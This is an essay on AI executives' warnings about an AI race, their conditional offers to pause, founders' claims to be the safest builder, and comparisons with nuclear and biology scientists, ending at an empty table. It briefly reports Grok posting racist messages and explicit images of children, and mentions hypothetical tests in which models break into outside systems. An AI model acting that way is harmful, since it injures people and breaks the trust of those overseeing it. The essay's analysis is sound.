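### Predictions that help to make themselves true

An executive who predicts a race can also help cause it. The sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because its customers hear it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy.

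Talk of inevitable AI could similarly make superintelligence arrive sooner than it would if people believed it could wait. An investor who thinks it is coming regardless would rather own part of it. An engineer sees no point in turning down the job, a rival hurries to avoid coming second, and a legislator drops a bill that she now thinks is futile.

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, found this kind of language in two 2024 essays, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. He argues that both men present advanced AI as the next stage of history, so neither raises slower development, or development led by other institutions, as an option. He draws on earlier research into how promises about a technology attract the money, talent and legitimacy that help people deliver it. But Barkett analyzed only the two texts, and he acknowledges that his method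 can't show whether they persuaded anyone.

Beliefs about the prize can matter as much as beliefs about the date. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. Their choices depend on how far apart they are, how much the winner gains, how bad it would be to lose control of AI, and how sure they are that the prize exists. In the model, raising the winner's advantage most reduces the range of cases in which an agreement is rational. President Trump assumed the largest possible advantage when he said that "whoever wins AI, wins."

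In one of the model's outcomes, the leader pauses and the laggard speeds up to close the gap. The laggard stops doing this once it thinks a catastrophe would be severe enough. An executive who convinces rivals of the danger may therefore make a joint halt easier to reach, but he undoes some of that if he also tells them the race is inevitable and the rewards of winning are enormous.

### Describing a race or disowning a choice

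Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham introduced the term "agency laundering" in 2019 for one way of hiding responsibility. Someone hands a decision to a technology or process, then lets it stop other people from demanding an explanation when things go wrong. In one of their cases, school officials evaluate teachers with an algorithm. If a teacher asks why she lost her job, the officials can point to her score, even though they chose the algorithm and decided how much its scores would count.

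The concept fits AI companies only loosely, because a race is not a tool that Anthropic uses to make decisions. But it suggests that an executive who mentions the race disowns his choice unless he also explains what his company decided, what else it could have done, and how its decision affected the race.

Defenders of the executives can fairly say that the race is real. Google, Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies would keep training models if Anthropic and OpenAI stopped, and an executive who left this out would mislead the public. An executive who mentions the race is evading responsibility only if he blames it for his own decision to join.

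Amodei's January remarks about an inevitable passage and the power humanity will be handed do poorly on this test when quoted alone, but his November essay does much better. In it, he writes that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI, and he rejects the comparison to a throw of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He also gives his reasons for building and admits that leading the race speeds it up, but he still needs to estimate by how much.

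In the same essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build it first, expects great benefits, and believes that people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise about safety. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants him to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If he would, he objects only to pausing without the others. If he wouldn't, rivals are not the only reason Anthropic continues, and he has to justify building AI by its benefits and his confidence that it can be done safely.

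### Offers to slow down if others do

A company that says the race forces it to continue can offer to slow down if its rivals do too. Daily Sabah reported that Anthropic's safety policy has, since February, separated what the company will refuse to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should avoid but won't give up alone. Its June proposal for a halt that no competitor could exploit followed the same distinction.

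Amodei's September plan has three steps. First, Anthropic and OpenAI would host outside evaluators, as they have promised. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, those countries' governments would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. According to The New Indian Express, Amodei set out four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

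Amodei stressed that pacing does not mean halting training. He saw little sense in the pause campaigners wanted in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers by studying them. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the attack on Hugging Face.

Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed versions of the plan within hours. But Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed all of it. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Trump rejected a slowdown, and Alberto reports that Beijing called the plan a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had given China little reason to welcome it, because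 he also wanted to keep American controls on chip exports.

Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) objects that the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them once they get in its way. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture because it wants governments to impose its own commitment on competitors. But a company that honestly feared its rivals' carelessness would want that too.

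The companies also face a legal obstacle. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a joint slowdown could look like an agreement among competitors to limit output, which US antitrust law restricts. Amodei asked for a waiver. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether coordination would be legal, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is OpenAI Pushing To ‘Pace’ AI Development*. These requests count in the companies' favor because the companies were trying to remove a barrier to the agreement they said they wanted. But a company doesn't need a waiver to slow down on its own.

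Whether a conditional offer accepts responsibility depends largely on the condition. Suppose two neighbors each promise to stop burning trash if the other does. The promises bind them if they set a date and can see each other's smoke. But if each will stop only when he is sure that nobody anywhere could take advantage, both can burn trash forever and still say they are willing to stop. Anthropic's June condition was close to the second kind.

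The September plan has a similar problem with evidence. Satellites can count missiles, but The New Indian Express notes that a data center training a successor model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. A company could therefore honestly say that it can't tell whether its rivals have slowed down. Amodei regards embedded evaluators as the key to solving this, so by hosting them Anthropic is supplying part of what a joint slowdown would need. But the evaluators would have to see enough, and thezvi says the companies have not given them the full employee-like access that was promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

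A company could also stop first. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a leading laboratory stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume if the others don't follow. He was replying to Scott Alexander, who opposes telling worried companies and employees to stop even if no one else does. According to thezvi's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks that a global pause is worth seeking but probably won't happen, and that stopping unilaterally would weaken the fallback of having companies that take alignment seriously. Irving's plan largely avoids this problem, because the laboratory keeps its staff and can resume capability research.

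Irving also denies that it is simply easier to get a company to promise to stop if others do than to get it to pause. The company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had stopped, and he doubts that companies tend to act on such evidence. A short pause avoids this problem at first, because the company only has to control its own work. Anthropic showed that this is possible when it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, as Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reported.

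On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for shared standards so that cautious laboratories would not fall behind careless ones. Developers would have to demonstrate safeguards before crossing each new threshold of capability. OpenAI also wrote that it "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. That sentence makes no exception for rivals, so if OpenAI means it, the chance that someone else will build superintelligence isn't a sufficient reason to continue. OpenAI did not say what finding would make it give up building superintelligence.

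## The claim that the company giving the warning is the safest builder

An executive who believes that somebody will build powerful AI anyway can argue that his own company should build it. People have founded at least four AI companies on some version of this argument, each time because they distrusted someone already building it.

### Four foundings

On May 25, 2015, Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public through Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that other evidence in the case showed the two men had agreed to build AI more safely than Google and Facebook. Musk told the jury that AI "could kill us all", according to Fortune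 (2026). He traced OpenAI's founding to a conversation in which Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival ahead of AI's.

OpenAI argued that it was safer than Google mainly because it was a nonprofit and didn't have to earn a return for investors. But the people it hoped to beat, including Legg at Google's DeepMind, had also worried about extinction.

By September 2017, OpenAI's founders distrusted one another. They were negotiating over a for-profit company, and Musk wanted majority ownership and initial control. In an email that OpenAI (2024) later published, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, told Musk and Altman that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and avoid "an AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI about as capable as a person at most tasks. Musk feared that Hassabis might become the dictator,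 and Brockman and Sutskever feared that Musk might. They also asked Altman whether AGI was "truly your primary motivation", and admitted that hopes of financial return had driven their own decisions. OpenAI chose which emails to publish while Musk was suing it, but this one also embarrasses OpenAI's own leaders.

Amodei came to distrust OpenAI while working there. Alexander writes that Amodei led a faction that put safety first, and that it usually lost to Brockman's faction, which put business first. In 2021 Amodei and several colleagues founded Anthropic. They had helped start the race they were worried about. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), members of the founding team worked out the scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves as developers add data and computing power, and then led the training of GPT-3.

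According to OpenAI, Musk's xAI began in March 2023, the same month he signed the letter calling for a six-month pause. Hagy (2023) described Musk and Altman as agreeing by July that a superintelligence could wipe out humanity, and as racing each other to build one that would not.

Sutskever tried to oust Altman in 2023, left OpenAI the next year and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. In its founding statement, the company promised to "advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead".

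### The argument for a careful company at the front

The founders' argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not this company does.
2. A careful company at the front can do research, set norms and influence laws in ways that others can't.
3. This company is more careful than whichever company would otherwise lead.
4. So this company should be at the front.

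In December 2025, the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika quoted a text attributed to Anthropic that calls building AI on these grounds "a calculated bet". The first premise is more plausible for one company than for all the leading companies together. The argument depends mostly on the second and third premises.

*Core views* makes the fullest case that safety research needs frontier models. As Kaplan said, some of the worst dangers may appear only near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model corrects its own answers against written principles. Researchers also need to see how a method changes as models grow. And if large models are very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only work on large models will produce convincing evidence of it. It adds that online access to another company's model isn't enough, because researchers need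 to study a model's internal workings and retrain it.

These are good reasons for safety researchers to have full access to large models, but weaker reasons for a company to lead. *Core views* itself warns only against working with systems "far behind the frontier". A laboratory a few months behind could do most of the same research.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and released it only after publicly available models had nearly caught up. In the meantime, OpenAI released ChatGPT and won enormous attention. Anthropic's delay is therefore some of the best evidence for the third premise, but it also shows that the company could do its research without pushing its rivals to hurry. Critics say Anthropic's leaders led early investors and employees to expect only "second-best" models, and that the company later said its models advanced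 the frontier but didn't acknowledge that its policy had changed.

The evidence on norms is better. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI published a comparable Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework the following May. They may not simply have copied Anthropic, since the nonprofit now called METR had helped to develop the idea. Altman's promise in September 2026 to match Anthropic's offer to host outside evaluators is a clearer case, because it came so soon after Amodei made the offer. Competitors probably take a safety practice more seriously when a leading company has shown that it can adopt it and stay competitive. But this influence could also do harm, because if rivals follow Anthropic when it adopts a policy, they may also feel freer to drop a pledge when Anthropic drops one.

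Amodei says Anthropic helped pass three state laws on disclosure. Lawmakers may listen more to a company the law will cover than to a campaigner, though that also makes regulatory capture easier.

How much a careful leader helps also depends on how hard the problem is. *Core views* describes three possibilities:

- In the optimistic one, existing methods are largely enough, and it matters little for extinction who leads.
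- In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible but a large research effort can prevent it.
- In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

A careful company's research therefore helps most in the intermediate case. In the pessimistic case, it helps only if the company recognizes the danger, stops and persuades everyone else to stop. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it should act as though it might be in the pessimistic case until it had enough evidence that it wasn't. It also conceded that this case might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, so a careful company could carry on in good faith until it was too late.

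### How a new company speeds up the race

A company that thinks it must be at the front has to keep up with the leading developers. In July 2017 Sutskever listed four things OpenAI needed "to be in the business of building safe AGI", none of which was a safety measure. It had to produce the best results every year, increase its stock of training chips from 600 to 5,000, more than double its staff by January 2019, and secure an overwhelming advantage in hardware.

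OpenAI also brought more money into the race. *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026) reports Kevin Scott's testimony that before ChatGPT, most people at Microsoft, his company, were very skeptical of OpenAI's claims. Microsoft, which was looking for a way to compete with Google, invested billions anyway. OpenAI's founders had wanted to stop Google from winning, and they ended up giving it a much richer competitor. Microsoft might have found another partner, but probably not one as good so soon.

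*Core views* admits the danger that "safety-motivated research accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies" and calls the choice a balancing act. It does not estimate how much Anthropic would accelerate deployment. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, his notes on the document, complains that it does not discuss how the company's actions would affect other laboratories. He also finds no discussion of the incentives of Anthropic's founders, funders and employees, all of whom he expects to face strong pressure to accelerate.

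Founders could make the race worse even if all of them were honest. Suppose ten people consider starting a careful AI company, and each company would in fact do more harm than good. After studying the question, each person has a one-in-five chance of wrongly concluding that his company would help. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, and on average two do. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. When anyone can act alone, the person who acts is likely to be the one who most overestimates the benefit. The founders of these companies knew one another and may have shared the same mistakes, which would make the calculation less exact. But it still shows why a founder should worry if well-informed people with the same fears have decided not to build.

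### Who decides which company is safest

Only one company can be the safest, so if four founders each say theirs is, at least three are wrong. An outsider with no reason to believe one founder over another should give each claim no more than a 25% chance of being true.

The founders knew things that outsiders didn't. Sutskever had worked with Altman for years, and Amodei had watched Brockman win arguments about safety. Their departures are good evidence that something was wrong at OpenAI, but much weaker evidence that the next company would stay careful, because OpenAI's founders had been just as sure of themselves. Musk wrote to the staff on the day OpenAI launched that "we have right on our side."

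The founders also chose different tests of carefulness, usually ones their rivals failed. OpenAI contrasted its nonprofit status with Google's pursuit of profit. Safe Superintelligence stressed that, unlike OpenAI, it had no product to distract it. The commenter on Hacker News thinks the real danger is that rich and powerful people will monopolize AI and keep it to themselves. By his test, Anthropic's tight control of its models makes it more dangerous.

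OpenAI soon changed its standard for safety. It had proposed to make AI safer by spreading the technology widely, but in January 2016, three weeks after the launch, Sutskever wrote to his co-founders that sharing everything could let someone unscrupulous build an unsafe system, so OpenAI should share less as it got closer to AGI. He still thought openness was right for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. He may have been right about the danger, but a company can always meet a safety standard that it is free to change in private.

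Brockman was frank about the value of appearing careful. "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground," he told Musk in a January 2018 email. To keep it, he wrote, OpenAI should try to remain a nonprofit, put more effort into safety, and make clear that it wouldn't risk destroying the world to win a race. He wanted OpenAI to earn its reputation by doing these things, so the email doesn't show that he was insincere. But he also wrote that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. That deadline passed in early 2021, and in 2026 OpenAI was still pausing training because it lacked adequate safeguards.

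Barkett describes a related habit, which he calls the self-exemption move, in the 2024 essays by Altman and Amodei. A writer criticizes a fault in others, presents himself as free of it, and then commits it. Amodei begins by explaining that he has avoided talking about AI's benefits because he doesn't want to sound like a propagandist and dislikes AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. He then predicts that AI could eliminate most cancer, double the human lifespan and secure the lasting triumph of liberal democracy.

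Barkett argues that caution alone does not explain Amodei's preface, because an honest qualification should narrow the claims that follow it, and the preface narrows nothing. He thinks the position of these companies pushes their leaders to write this way, and he does not accuse Amodei of bad faith. He also observes that neither essay mentions competitors or revenue, although each describes a future that seems to depend on companies like the author's.

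Barkett's reading fits Amodei better than Altman. In the passage that Barkett reads as self-exemption, Altman briefly admits that AI carries serious risks and doesn't criticize anyone else. Both essays are mainly about benefits, so Barkett shows that Amodei excused himself from the charge of hype, which is different from the charge of imposing a risk on everyone.

At the OpenAI trial, Musk testified that only people free of the need to make money could build AGI safely, then acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, implied that Musk's fears grew whenever someone else was in charge. Axios added that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had posted racist messages and generated explicit images of children, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Musk's company is the careful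 one.

A company can be justified in exempting itself from its own warning. A surgeon may warn people against untrained surgeons and still operate, because anyone can check her training and results. AI executives who say their company is the safest builder need evidence that anyone can check in the same way.

### Whether carefulness survives the need for money

Brockman wanted OpenAI to try to remain a nonprofit. Fourteen months later, OpenAI announced a company that could pay investors a limited return. *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (Axios, 2026) reported that Altman told the jury a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. He may be right about the cost, as Musk had told OpenAI in 2018 that it needed "billions per year immediately". If so, OpenAI could not both reach the front and keep the nonprofit structure that was supposed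 to make it safer than Google. The jury didn't settle whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the mission, because it found that Musk had sued too late.

Safe Superintelligence tried hardest to avoid this problem. It promised a business model "insulated from short-term commercial pressures", though Hetzner (2024) noted that it didn't explain how it would pay its bills and reward its investors. By late August 2026 it had raised $7 billion. According to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress toward a product, and one said a first language model was only days away. The founding statement had promised a single product, a safe superintelligence. Releasing a language model first would suggest that the company had changed its plan after two years of taking investors' money, though the release wouldn't necessarily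 be careless.

Anthropic's founders control its votes, which protects it better than most companies, but it too has dropped a pledge to pause.

### Independent evidence that a company is safer

In *Core views*, Anthropic promised to let an independent organization evaluate the capabilities and safety of its models. Outside evaluation is the right kind of evidence, but an evaluation of Anthropic alone can't show that it is safer than OpenAI. To show that, the same evaluators would have to run the same tests on both companies' models, with the same access, and publish the results regardless of which company did better.

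Comparing the companies' safety would also require counting incidents fairly. Suppose one company runs 10,000 tests in which a model could break into an outside system, and reports 10 break-ins. A second runs 500 such tests and reports 2. The first company reports five times as many break-ins, but its rate is one per 1,000 tests, compared with one per 250 for the second. Without the number of tests, the public might punish the company that tested more. The tests would also have to be about equally difficult, and someone outside the companies would have to check the count.

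The third premise is about how a company behaves, so results from models aren't enough. Evaluators could record how often each company delayed or canceled a release before anything went wrong, and how often an outsider's objection changed its decision. Internal documents would also help. The public learned what OpenAI's founders said to one another about control and money only because Musk sued. Barkett wants public forums that would make the companies present their commercial interests as such, open to challenge like anyone else's.

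Evidence that Anthropic was the most careful company would support the third premise but not be enough to establish the conclusion, because Anthropic could still add more danger by speeding up its rivals than it removed. The safest of five companies could also be far too dangerous, so evaluators should estimate each company's risk as well as rank the companies.

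## Scientists and engineers who warned about what they were building

Dan Hendrycks compared the 2023 statement on extinction to the atomic scientists' warnings about their own invention, as Popular Science reported. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, used the same comparison to criticize the signatories, likening them in Undark to "a score of modern-day Oppenheimers". He thought most of them were sincere but that market forces had also shaped the statement.

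Scientists who saw danger in their own work have responded in different ways. Some asked a government to build the weapon faster, one left the project, and a group of biologists postponed their own experiments and asked everyone else to do the same. How well AI executives compare with them depends on what each person warned of, whom they warned, whether they stopped, what they stood to gain, and what changed afterwards.

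### Szilard's letter and the race with Germany

In August 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein helped revise and signed. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* prints the text. Einstein warned that a chain reaction in uranium might lead to bombs, and that a single bomb, carried by boat, could destroy a whole port. He added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovakian mines it had taken over. He suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone to secure a supply of uranium and "speed up the experimental work".

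The letter was thus both a warning and a request to build. Roosevelt set up a committee and provided $6,000 for research, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), and the government began a full effort to build the bomb two years later. Szilard stood to gain a little, since the letter described his research and asked for money for similar work, and a critic could have called it a grant application. The physics in the letter was nevertheless sound.

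Altman made much the same argument for beating Google to powerful AI. Szilard's fear of a rival turned out to be mistaken, because Germany gave up its bomb project during the war. Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have never lifted a finger." Sincere, well-informed people can therefore wrongly believe that someone else is about to build the same thing, and they may find out only after building it themselves.

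### The Chicago scientists' secret warnings

By the spring of 1945 Germany was beaten, and Szilard wanted to stop the bomb from being used in war. He took a memorandum to James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state, but Byrnes refused to show it to President Truman, according to the Nuclear Museum. On June 1 a government committee concluded that the United States should bomb Japan as soon as possible and without warning, as the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017) recounts. Arthur Compton, who had reportedly set a limit on the risk of igniting the atmosphere, told the project's scientists in Chicago about the committee's conclusion.

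Seven of them, including Szilard, replied on June 11. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) described themselves as aware of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". They expected a nuclear arms race and considered three ways the United States might protect itself:

- Secrecy would fail within a few years, because foreign scientists already knew the basic physics.
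- Buying up the world's uranium would fail, because the Soviet Union almost certainly had some.
- Building more bombs than anyone else would not prevent a surprise attack, and might tempt a weaker enemy to strike first.

The Franck Report concluded that the only remaining option was an international agreement with real inspections, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust it required. The report proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. It argued that even someone who thought an agreement was hopeless should want to keep the bomb secret for longer, to extend the American lead. It predicted that other countries might need three or four years to overcome that lead, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

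The Army kept the document secret, so few people could read it. A military censor also inked out parts of it, including a full sentence after the explanation that fear of Germany had driven the work.

In July 1945, Szilard and 69 colleagues tried again with *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945). They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. In a cover letter dated July 4, Szilard told colleagues at other sites that many people condemned Germans for their silence under the Nazis, and that the project's scientists would have less excuse for staying silent. Truman did not see the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima, according to the museum's introduction to the *Szilard Petition*. Officials later listed the signatories as "Important" or "Not Important" and noted when many of them had left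 the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that officials used these lists to punish people.

The Chicago scientists owned no part of the project, but they had some interests of their own. Franck and his colleagues wanted support for further nuclear research, and controls that left peaceful work as free as safety allowed. Still, they had little to gain personally from opposing the use of the bomb, and they risked their jobs by doing so.

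### Rotblat left and Oppenheimer stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project to deter Hitler from using an atomic bomb. In the *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year, when it became clear that the Germans had abandoned their bomb, Rotblat asked to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

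Security officers had accused Rotblat of planning to give the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. They conceded their file was worthless, but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. He agreed to say he was worried about his wife in Poland. He did not publish his account of the decision until 1985, in *Leaving the bomb project*.

Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany. He thought most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work. Of those who did, he said, most stayed because they were curious whether their calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. People who join a dangerous project to beat a rival can therefore find new reasons to continue once the rival drops out.

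Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the bomb. Glover thought a refusal could be justified by its influence on other people, even when a replacement was waiting, but the officers prevented Rotblat from having that influence, whereas Coxon could explain himself to a hundred million readers. Rotblat's later work did have influence. He helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists discussed nuclear weapons, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with them.

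J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos until the atomic bomb was ready. By 1949 he chaired the General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission. The commission asked the committee whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing bombs. All eight members at the meeting opposed the effort, although they gave the bomb a better than even chance of working within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

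Oppenheimer and five others wrote that a hydrogen bomb "should never be produced" because it might become a weapon of genocide. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge against it, and thought existing instruments could probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge. Oppenheimer's group also answered the argument that the Soviets might build one anyway, writing that an American program would not deter them and that the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its existing atomic bombs.

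Truman overruled the committee's opposition to the hydrogen bomb in January 1950. Herbert York, who later directed a weapons laboratory, judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee had been basically correct. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer testified at a 1954 security hearing that the committee's opposition had not been unqualified and permanent, and a lawyer read his own words back to him. He lost his security clearance over his opposition to the bomb, though the case also concerned his past ties to Communists.

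Oppenheimer's committee opposed building the hydrogen bomb, but in the same document it recommended more work on small atomic weapons for the battlefield and urgent studies of how to produce more bomb fuel. AI executives also distinguish between the systems they sell now and more powerful ones they fear. The committee, however, told its government not to build the more powerful weapon even if a rival might. OpenAI came close to this position when it said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, but its statement doesn't specify the point at which it would stop.

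### The biologists who stopped their own experiments

In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was working on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in human intestines. She described the plan at a summer course, as Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition", according to Fredrickson (1991) in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Berg could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he postponed the experiment.

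By 1973 Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer in San Francisco had made bacteria copy recombinant DNA. According to Time's *Doomsday*, other scientists asked for their materials, some to do the kind of tumor-virus experiment that Berg had given up. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in Science, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in which they asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumors, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

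The letter's signers admitted that they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and they accepted that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile experiments. They named the experiments, so any biologist could tell whether his own was among them. Cohen and Boyer were leaders in the new technique, so their signing was roughly equivalent to Altman and Amodei signing a promise to postpone their next training runs.

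Scientists everywhere observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, and most agreed that the research could resume under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines the next year, which required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria for riskier experiments. In some cases, researchers had to use a strain so weak that only one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. The NIH funded most of the research, so it could cut off funding to anyone who broke the rules.

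Within a few years, researchers found that the dangers were minimal. That doesn't make the warning dishonest or the pause foolish, since the scientists had said they didn't know how large the risk was, and finding out delayed their work for only a fairly short time.

### What the scientists gained at Asilomar

Stanford filed for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the pause. Berg was "horrified" when he found out a few weeks before the conference he was organizing, according to Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) recounts that an organizer, evidently Berg, kept quiet about the application. Had participants known, they might have suspected that the researchers would accept any rules that ended the moratorium and let them profit. Boyer co-founded the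 biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and the patent eventually earned $250 million, according to Asimov's *The Biorisk Question*.

Berg was sincere and had given up an experiment of his own, but he was not candid about the money. The people at Asilomar needed to know about the patent to judge their colleagues' advice. His silence may have saved the conference and its safety rules, and AI executives could justify softening what they say in a similar way.

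Other critics think the scientists were protecting their independence. The historian Susan Wright, quoted in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, calls the conference "an inherently political event" meant to support an earlier decision in favor of voluntary controls. She thinks the organizers therefore had to keep military, industrial and medical uses off the agenda. No public-interest groups took part, according to InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering*. Cobb writes that participants accepted rules because they feared harsher ones from the federal government. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), one of the few non-scientists there had the job of telling the others how severely society would punish them if a dangerous organism escaped.

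Later events partly support the critics. In 1977 Norton Zinder, who had signed the 1974 letter, lobbied against a restrictive bill in New York, and the governor vetoed it. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill for a federal commission also failed, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015). Yi describes how researchers in San Francisco broke the new guidelines while racing to clone the insulin gene. Members of the Soviet delegation, meanwhile, were involved in a secret biological weapons program, Cobb reports, so an agreement among scientists did nothing about the worst use of the technology.

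The public was not reassured either. Berg told a senator that the aftermath had become "nightmarish and disastrous" for him and many colleagues, according to Distillations. According to an extract published by the Center for Genetics and Society, self-regulation of this kind secures scientists' autonomy for a while but eventually leads to distrust. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016), however, concludes from the history of the first NIH guidelines that scientists can regulate themselves effectively.

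This criticism applies more strongly to AI companies. Anthropic wrote its own Responsible Scaling Policy and has loosened it several times. The biologists' funder, the NIH, could at least punish them, and it did not own shares in their laboratories.

### Bird flu and mirror life

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, made forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board asked them to leave key details out of their papers because it feared someone would use them to start a pandemic. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced a pause on such work, which was planned for 60 days but lasted about a year.

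They stopped after finishing the disputed experiments and after other people had raised the alarm. In their announcement they defended the research and said they needed to explain its benefits more clearly. The pause gave governments time to discuss new rules, but it also helped the researchers keep control of their field. It was more like the AI companies' pauses of 2026, most of which followed break-ins or other incidents, than like Berg's decision in 1971. In 2014 the US government suspended funding for some research of this type, which suggests the researchers' own pause had not settled the matter.

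The warning about mirror life came much earlier in the work. Many of life's molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognize it, so it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

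In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in Science that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life, unless compelling evidence emerged that they would be safe. They also asked funders not to support the attempt. One of the 38, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had worked toward a mirror cell and gave up the goal. The group thought a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away. They accepted research on individual mirror molecules, which might make useful drugs.

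Cobb took part in a conference at Asilomar in February 2025. One of the appeals published there rejected the idea that mirror life is inevitable. He concludes that people need to debate a technology before it becomes "a commercial reality", because large financial interests make it very hard to restrict afterwards. It is too early to know whether the warning about mirror life will work, but Adamala and her colleagues gave it when little would be lost by stopping.

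### How the AI executives compare

| Speakers | Warning and audience | Whether they stopped | What they stood to gain | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
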